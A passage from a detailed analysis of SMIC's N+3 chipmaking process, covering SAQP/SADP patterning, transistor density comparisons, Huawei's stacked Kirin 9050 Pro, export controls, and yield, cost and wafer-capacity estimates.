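M0's 32.5nm pitch is too fine for SADP. Its wires also vary in width between 21.5 and 24nm, which Ahmad and Wagner interpret as the four-part sequence of SAQP. In M1 and M2 they found only two alternating widths, which fits SADP. SemiWiki instead lists M1 as SAQP with three cuts. M1's 38nm pitch doesn't settle the question, because it is right at the SADP limit. The wire widths favour SADP, and the closely packed breaks that SemiWiki describes are evidence more about the cuts than about how SMIC made the lines. M4 to M6 have pitches of 80 to 82nm, which a single exposure can print.

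SemiWiki estimates that M0 took four exposures if SMIC used self-aligned cutting and five if it did not. In a 2019 paper, TSMC showed M0 wires made with five immersion exposures, at a pitch that SemiWiki puts at 35nm. The breaks in the wires were badly shaped. A very small rectangular cut prints as an ellipse or circle, which can leave pointed remnants at the ends of the wires. Self-aligned cutting avoids this by allowing longer, straighter cuts.

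The fins are harder to interpret. In the processor cores they come in pairs, with about 32nm between the two fins in a pair and alternately 78 and 88nm between one pair and the next. SMIC could have produced this by printing one mandrel per pair, at alternating distances of 110 and 120nm, but Ahmad and Wagner consider such a print unusual. They also examined a block of memory, where the fins follow a more complicated sequence, and concluded that SMIC printed mandrels at a 128nm pitch and used SAQP to reach 32nm. This would give a regular grid, from which SMIC could remove the fins it did not need. But removing fins from a regular 32nm grid should leave gaps of 64 or 96nm rather than the measured 78 and 88nm, so the evidence for SAQP is weaker here than for M0.

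The fins are well made. They are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and their tops are less rounded. Tall, narrow fins carry more current and give the gate better control over it, but they are more fragile.

### How much of the gain is layout

Nobody counted the transistors to get the 113.4 million figure. Ahmad and Wagner calculated it from the sizes of two common circuits, giving a 60% weight to a small logic gate and 40% to a flip-flop, which stores one bit. For similar cell designs, the result depends only on the gate pitch multiplied by the cell height. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's whole advantage comes from its shorter cells:

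107.7 × 240 / 228 = 113.4

N+3 and N6 also have the same M2 pitch, nominally 40nm. An N6 cell is 6 M2 tracks high and an N+3 cell is 5.7, so DTCO accounts for the 5% difference in height. For example, SMIC saves height by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the working transistor, whereas N6 places it beside the transistor.

The step from N+2 to N+3 was larger. The same formula gives a density gain of (63 × 252) / (57 × 228) = 1.22. About half of this came from the tighter gate pitch, a quarter from the tighter M2 pitch, and a quarter from the drop from 6 tracks to 5.7, which is DTCO. SADP can print both pitches.

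The 32.5nm M0 pitch is not in the formula, but it lets SMIC fit five M0 wires between the power lines at the top and bottom of each cell, where N+2 and N6 have four. At a 40nm pitch, five wires would have needed a cell at least 30nm taller. SMIC therefore used SAQP for M0 to make a short cell easier to wire. SMIC also fits three M1 wires to every two gates, whereas N6 has one per gate. This also makes connections easier, but it complicates the layout and patterning.

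Measurements of whole circuit blocks broadly support the calculation. The formula predicts that the same logic should take up 18% less area on N+3. The Kirin 9030's mid-sized processor core, whose design hardly changed from the N+2 version, shrank by about 22%, and Ahmad and Wagner attribute the extra reduction to better layout. Memory arrays in one of the main caches shrank by 18%, but part of that reduction came from bringing N+2's unusually large memory cells closer to a typical size.

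### "5nm-class" and "tighter than Intel 18A"

N+3 was described as "5nm-class" before any teardown. *Kirin 9030* (Chen, 2025) traced the density figure behind that description, 125 million transistors per mm², to a March 2025 post on the Chinese social network Weibo. It calculated that this density would imply a cell height of about 218nm if the gate pitch were 54nm. The actual cell height was 228nm and the actual gate pitch was 57nm, and the actual density was 9% lower than the Weibo figure.

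TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's 5nm process at about 138 million transistors per mm², which makes N+3 about 18% less dense. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* groups N+3 with improved 7nm processes.

Some commentary understated the shrink. In *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, Tom's Hardware took TechInsights' wording to mean that the gate pitch had not changed meaningfully, but Ahmad and Wagner later measured a 9.5% reduction.

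N+3 has a smaller M0 pitch than Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A (32.5nm against 36nm), but M0 pitch is the wrong basis for comparing the two processes. M0 only connects transistors within a cell. Transistor density is a broader measure, and N+3's is 38% below that of Intel's densest 18A cells. 18A can also go down to an M0 pitch of about 32nm, as Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out. Intel has less need to do so because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, leaving the front for signals.

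The gap in power consumption is wider. In the tests that Ahmad and Wagner cite, the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core drew 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small efficiency cores did 20% more integer work on 1 watt, or 5.4 times as much work per watt. SMIC's process is only partly responsible, because Huawei's core designs are also behind. Apple's M1 core from 2020 was 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power, and it did 35% more work per clock cycle, a measure that depends on the core's design. The two causes are hard to separate, since a denser process leaves room for more elaborate cores.

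### Two dies in one footprint

Huawei launched its latest flagship processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026. It gains density by stacking two dies of about 121 mm² each, with their copper contacts bonded directly together. Huawei calls the design LogicFolding.

Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory slice the chip open. The chip has two stacked dies, and each major block spans both. In the fastest core, most of the calculation units are on the upper die, and the caches lie directly beneath the units that load and store data. This replaces long horizontal wires with short vertical ones. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals up through the lower die, and the clear space they need takes up about 8% of its usable area.

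The chip's lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits, although Huawei presents the chip as stacked logic. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, questions how much logic Huawei has stacked.

Bùi reports that SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on N+2. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), credits the same attribution to an X user, @Taog_1575, who had studied die photographs published by Kurnal Insights. Putting memory on the older process makes sense, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed which processes were used. Die photographs are also weaker evidence than the pitch measurements used to identify N+3 in the Kirin 9030.

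*Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the chip has 55% more transistors per mm² "at the same process node". Huawei gives figures of about 155 million per mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million for the 9050 Pro. The Kirin 9030 Pro figure is well above the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculated for N+3 logic, so Huawei must be counting differently.

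More importantly, Huawei divides the transistors on both dies by the area of one. If the 238 million are spread over two equal dies, the average is 119 million per mm² of silicon, fewer than in the Kirin 9030 Pro by Huawei's own measure. Stacking two Kirin 9030 Pro dies would have doubled that chip's figure to 310 million without finer lines. Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million. By the same method, AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks two TSMC dies, reaches 460 million in 2026, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

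Stacking dies can still improve a chip, because shorter wires waste less energy. Huawei claims that at equal performance the 9050 Pro's AI cores use 66% less power, its graphics cores 58% less and its fast processor cores 41% less. But these savings don't depend on finer patterning, and each phone now needs two large dies instead of one.

### Room for another process

Patents give some idea of how SMIC might print finer lines, although many patented methods never reach a factory. Fred Chen's Substack article *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* analyses a patent application that SMIC first filed in October 2024. The application describes a metal layer divided into zones. Some zones use SAQP at pitches down to 24nm, and others use LELE at pitches down to 38nm, where designers can vary the width and spacing of the wires more freely.

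The first mask prints the mandrels for the SAQP zones. The later masks form or trim wires in the LELE zones while cutting or blocking them in the SAQP zones. The whole layer needs up to five masks, the same number as SAQP alone. With five signal wires per cell, a 24nm pitch could give cells 156nm high, similar to those in TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes. Chen nevertheless thinks the main aim is flexible design, because the looser LELE zones lower the average density.

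SiCarrier, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, has patented a version of SAQP for wires at a 28nm pitch, the M0 pitch of TSMC's 5nm process. The method uses self-aligned cutting, with one cut after the first spacers form and another after the second material is added. As patented, it needs only three exposures, but SemiWiki expects a real layout to need four, because two cut masks could not place all the breaks close enough together.

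Ahmad and Wagner outline a less drastic successor, which they call N+4. SMIC could shorten the cell by about 15% by going back from five M0 wires per cell to four and narrowing the space between the two types of transistor in each cell. With a cell height of 198nm and a gate pitch of 54nm, the density would be about 138 million transistors per mm², level with TSMC's 5nm process.

Gate pitch is probably not the main obstacle for the scanners, since Intel reached 54nm with immersion lithography. SemiWiki concludes that SMIC's slow progress on gate pitch has other causes, much as Jones suspected in 2022. The wires would be harder to print. Keeping 5.7 tracks in a 198nm cell would require an M2 pitch of about 35nm, which is below the SADP limit, so M2 would need SAQP. Keeping three M1 wires for every two gates would require an M1 pitch of 36nm, which would probably need SAQP too. SMIC could instead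 relax M1 to 54nm, with one wire per gate, but cells would then be harder to connect. N+4 could therefore need SAQP for two or three of its lowest metal layers, while N+3 probably needs it for one.

After that, Ahmad and Wagner expect the larger gains to come from moving power connections to the back of the wafer. They estimate this could raise density to about 164 million transistors per mm² while letting M0 relax slightly to 34nm. SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer and align patterns on both sides of it, and the process would cost much more than an EUV process of similar density.

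## What is known of SMIC's yield, cost and output under export controls

### What the controls cover

SMIC makes N+2 and N+3 with imported immersion scanners, so its output depends partly on which machines it could buy before each export control took effect. It never got an EUV machine. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, US pressure stopped ASML from delivering one to SMIC in 2019, which would have been China's first. Fortune (2024) reported that the Dutch government had not issued an export licence, and ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China.

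In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell the company US technology. The department said it would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only at 10nm and below, including EUV. This policy of refusal did not cover equipment that can also make older chips, such as immersion scanners. In October 2022 the US extended its controls from named companies to categories of factory. US suppliers, and US citizens wherever they worked, needed a licence to support any Chinese plant making logic chips at 16nm or 14nm or below.

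Immersion scanners stayed available for longer because ASML builds them in the Netherlands. In early 2023 the US, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict them, and Dutch licensing began that September. The leading immersion models all have the same NA, so the rules distinguish them by overlay rather than resolution. The Dutch rule at first covered machines with an overlay of 1.5nm or better. In October 2023 the US added machines with an overlay of up to 2.4nm if they were going to advanced factories, and a year later the Netherlands took over licensing them. ASML lists an overlay of 2.5nm for its NXT:1965Ci, which appears to put that model just outside the limit. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* reports that Dutch officials also revoked ASML's licence to export two of its best immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

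The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, explains that it would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment. On 5 December 2026 the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reported that Congress was trying to attach the bill, which had not become law, to the annual defence bill before its year-end recess.

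### Why installed scanners matter

The servicing clause could affect SMIC more than another sales ban would, because SMIC already has many machines. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* estimated that SMIC had more than a hundred DUV machines and that they could process well over 100,000 7nm wafers a month.

A rough calculation suggests that this is physically possible. ASML counts 34 lithography steps for a 7nm chip, so 100,000 wafers need 3.4 million exposures. If 100 scanners ran all month, each would need to expose about 47 wafers an hour, less than a quarter of the rated speed of ASML's immersion models. But some of SMIC's DUV machines are older types that work without water and cannot print the finest layers. SMIC would also have to take scanners away from other products. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026)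 reports that SMIC's factories were already running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

Chinese chipmakers kept buying ASML's machines while they could, spending €8.92 billion in 2024, or 41% of ASML's system sales, according to Nikkei Asia. The machines need regular servicing and spare parts from ASML, and most of the world's photoresist comes from Japan. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2023 that the new restrictions did not cover the servicing, the parts or the photoresist.

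Multiple patterning also needs many machines for etching, deposition and inspection, and the controls on these had another gap. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relays research by CSIS, a Washington think tank, whose industry sources said that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei factory in Dongguan had legally bought the kinds of equipment SMIC needs. The rules restricted these machines by user and purpose rather than for all of China, and SiEn and Pensun had told US suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14nm.

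China can now make much of this equipment itself, though with some loss of quality. Nikkei Asia reports that using domestic machines has significantly reduced SMIC's yield, but that the company keeps trying them out because it may lose access to foreign ones.

### Yield

Nobody has published a measured yield for N+2 or N+3. The available figures come from analysts' estimates and anonymous reports, and most concern AI accelerators.

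Very little is known about SMIC's yield, cost and output for phone chips. In January 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted that SMIC could not produce commercially meaningful volumes without EUV. Fortune quoted him as saying, "The yield is going to kill you." US Commerce Department officials said they had seen no evidence of 7nm production "at scale". An anonymous tipster later claimed a yield of 60 to 70% for a SMIC "5nm" process, but Wccftech also quoted another tipster who said the first had made it up.

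More figures are available for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The Ascend 910C joins two dies, each essentially the die of the older 910B. Each measures about 665 mm², more than six times the area of the Kirin 9000S. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) gives an estimate by Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh, and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* gives one by Morgan Stanley.

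| Date | Chip | Yield | Basis | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C, on N+2 | nearly 40%, target 60% | unnamed sources | Tsai and Li |
| 2025 | 7nm chips with every part working | 20% | CSIS, apparently from industry sources | Wccftech |
| May 2025 | Ascend 910C | about 30% | analyst's estimate | TechNode |
| 2025 | SMIC's AI chips | 30% by the end of the year | analysts' forecast | Wccftech |

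The estimates may differ partly because CSIS's 20% counts only fully working chips, while the others may include chips that Huawei can sell with faulty cores switched off. It is also unclear how far the 910C figures apply to SMIC, because Epoch AI notes that many of the chip's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

If the figures do describe SMIC's dies, they can also be used to estimate the yield of its phone chips. The yield formula for random defects converts each figure into a defect density, and that density gives the yield of a smaller chip on the same process.

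| Yield of a 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Yield of a 107 mm² phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 38% | 77% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 48% | 82% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 58% | 86% |

So a process that makes mostly defective accelerators could still have a fairly high yield on phone chips. The calculation ignores chips that work but are too slow or use too much power, and it applies to N+2, not N+3. Even so, the rumoured 60 to 70% yield is not absurd for N+3. On a 140 mm² chip, about the size of the Kirin 9030, that yield would mean 0.25 to 0.36 defects per cm², a somewhat higher density than on N+2.

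The table includes a 400 mm² column because Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about that size. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to improve yield, since it expected to depend much more on SMIC for this chip. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm² or 143 of 400 mm². At 0.18 defects per cm², about 24 of the large dies or 69 of the small ones would work. The smaller design gets about 1.7 times as much working silicon from each wafer, but Huawei has to get more performance from less area per chip.

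### Cost and price

SMIC does not publish wafer prices for N+2 or N+3, and Ahmad and Wagner say only that N+3 cannot match TSMC's N6 on cost. The only figure in circulation is a weak one from a tipster quoted by Wccftech, who put the cost of SMIC's 5nm chips 50% higher because of DUV.

A 50% increase in wafer cost is at least plausible. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that doubling the cost of lithography on a 14nm-class process would make each wafer about 19% more expensive. Lithography costs would therefore have to rise about 3.6-fold to add 50% on their own, but multiple patterning also adds etches and film depositions, which would account for part of the increase.

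If an SMIC wafer costs 1.5 times as much as a TSMC wafer, and SMIC has 0.18 defects per cm² against TSMC's 0.1, a working phone chip would cost SMIC about 1.6 times what it would cost TSMC. A working 665 mm² die would cost about 2.6 times as much.

This may matter less in dollars than it seems. At an assumed $15,000 a wafer, SMIC's processed silicon would cost about $31 for each working phone chip and $1,250 for each 910C, before packaging and memory, while high-end accelerators can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The lost output is more serious, because a wafer that yields about 490 working phone chips yields only enough working dies for 12 accelerators.

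### Wafers, yield or memory

Estimates of SMIC's advanced wafer capacity differ by more than a factor of two. The highest published estimate comes from the capacity model in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025). TrendForce, citing Nikkei in February 2026, gives a much lower starting point for China's combined 7nm and 5nm output.

| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure is |
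|---|---|---|
| CSIS's sources, via Wccftech | 50,000 by the end of 2025 | SMIC's reported target for 7nm |
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | analysts' estimate for SMIC, 7nm and below |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | under 20,000, rising to 100,000 in one to two years | press report of output and plans |
| Morgan Stanley, via Wccftech | 7,000 in 2025 | analysts' estimate, mainly for Ascend |

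Huawei needed few of these wafers for its 2025 plans. According to Tsai and Li, it planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, which would take 500,000 dies because each 910C has two. At a 40% yield, that is about 1,300 wafers a month. Mizuho forecast 700,000 Ascend chips of all types. Even if all of them had been 910Cs made by SMIC at a 30% yield, they would have required fewer than 5,000 wafers a month.

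SemiAnalysis concluded that SMIC could easily support much higher output, with at most 20,000 wafers a month producing "millions of Ascend die per month". That figure looks too high for the 910C. 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million of its dies, and at a 30% yield about 480,000 would work. This is still enough for 240,000 accelerators a month, far more than Huawei was shipping.

In that scenario, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would run out first. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor, and each 910C needs eight. The US announced controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in the month before they took effect. China imported about 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. At 240,000 accelerators a month, that stock would last less than seven months, so further growth would depend on HBM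 from Chinese factories or on smuggling.

By mid-2026 the shortage seemed to have moved to wafers. Liang and Li (2026) write in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity is a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia's chips than China's ability to design its own. Cambricon, one of the Chinese designers competing for that capacity, needs wafers that Huawei also wants for accelerators and phones to meet its 2026 target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

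This competition is easier to explain if capacity is nearer Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month than SemiAnalysis's 60,000. At 20,000, a large Ascend programme would leave almost nothing for other designers, whereas 60,000 should be enough for several, and memory would again be the more likely limit. In either case, raising yield from 30% to 60% would double the number of accelerators without adding scanners.

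### Chinese scanners and a second factory

If the controls tighten, SMIC will need scanners that China can build and maintain itself. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed organisation in Shanghai had brought together several companies' immersion teams, in an effort coordinated with Huawei. The organisation planned to build about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

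Little is known about how well the Chinese machines work, and neither their speed nor their overlay is public. HotHardware reports that they trail ASML's in performance and reliability and still need important parts from abroad, mostly from Japan. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier prototype from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, was rated for 28nm chips, with 7nm through multiple patterning as a later goal. Its resolution may well be adequate for 7nm, but the overlay needed to place the cuts is harder to achieve.

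If all 20 of the machines planned for 2027 each processed 47 wafers an hour, as in the earlier calculation, they could support about 20,000 7nm wafers a month. That would equal or exceed Nikkei's figure for China's whole output, so 20 machines would matter more than the comparison with ASML suggests. But the first machines are going to factories partly for evaluation, and Chinese lithography machines have a poor record. An executive told Nikkei Asia that a much simpler scanner from SMEE, China's established lithography company, still did not work properly after a year in a customer's factory.

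SMIC's processes also seem to be spreading to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai with help from Huawei. Huali planned a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC, was already using the line for prototypes.

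Reuters could not establish how Huali had developed the process or whose machines it used. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* also calls it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process. A few thousand wafers would not change China's total much in 2026, but a second producer would make controls aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

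### Whether poor economics matter

Frank Rohmund of Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's scanners, thinks China cannot compete commercially using multiple patterning. He thinks the technique can reach 5nm-class chips, but only with low yields, high costs and large subsidies (Sohail, 2026, *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise*). *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also cites experts who doubt that further advances would be economically viable.

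For sales outside China, the figures support Rohmund. A foreign customer that can buy from TSMC has no reason to pay perhaps 1.6 times as much for a phone chip that also uses more power, and the penalty is greater for a large accelerator. N+4 would probably make this worse because it would need SAQP for more layers.

The comparison with TSMC matters much less inside China, because Huawei cannot buy from TSMC. Tsai and Li report that Ascend production became profitable for the first time at a yield of nearly 40%, which suggests customers were paying enough to cover the failed dies. The state also supports supply and demand. Nikkei Asia reports that a national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) in 2024, and Beijing has urged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even though Washington now allows Nvidia to sell them some of its better chips. Ahmad and Wagner argue that chips good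 enough for phones, networking and running AI models can matter strategically even if they don't match TSMC's.

SMIC's accounts are consistent with this view but don't prove it. James reports that the company's net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and that it was raising prices. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter. But these results cover the whole company, and the growth its co-chief executive described came from power-management, memory and controller chips, most of which do not need a 7nm process. Profits on older chips could be covering losses on N+2 and N+3.

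Wennink's prediction has held up less well than Rohmund's. Huawei used N+2 in three successive generations of phone processors before moving to N+3, so yield did not prevent commercial production of small chips. He was closer to the truth about accelerators. Subsidies can cover the cost of a wafer on which 70% of the dies fail, but SMIC has too few wafers to easily make up for the lost accelerators.

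In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged that China still relied on DUV and said EUV remained essential for advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). He presented LogicFolding as a way to compensate for the lack of EUV, but it increases demand for wafers, since a Kirin 9050 Pro uses about 1.7 times as much silicon as a Kirin 9030.
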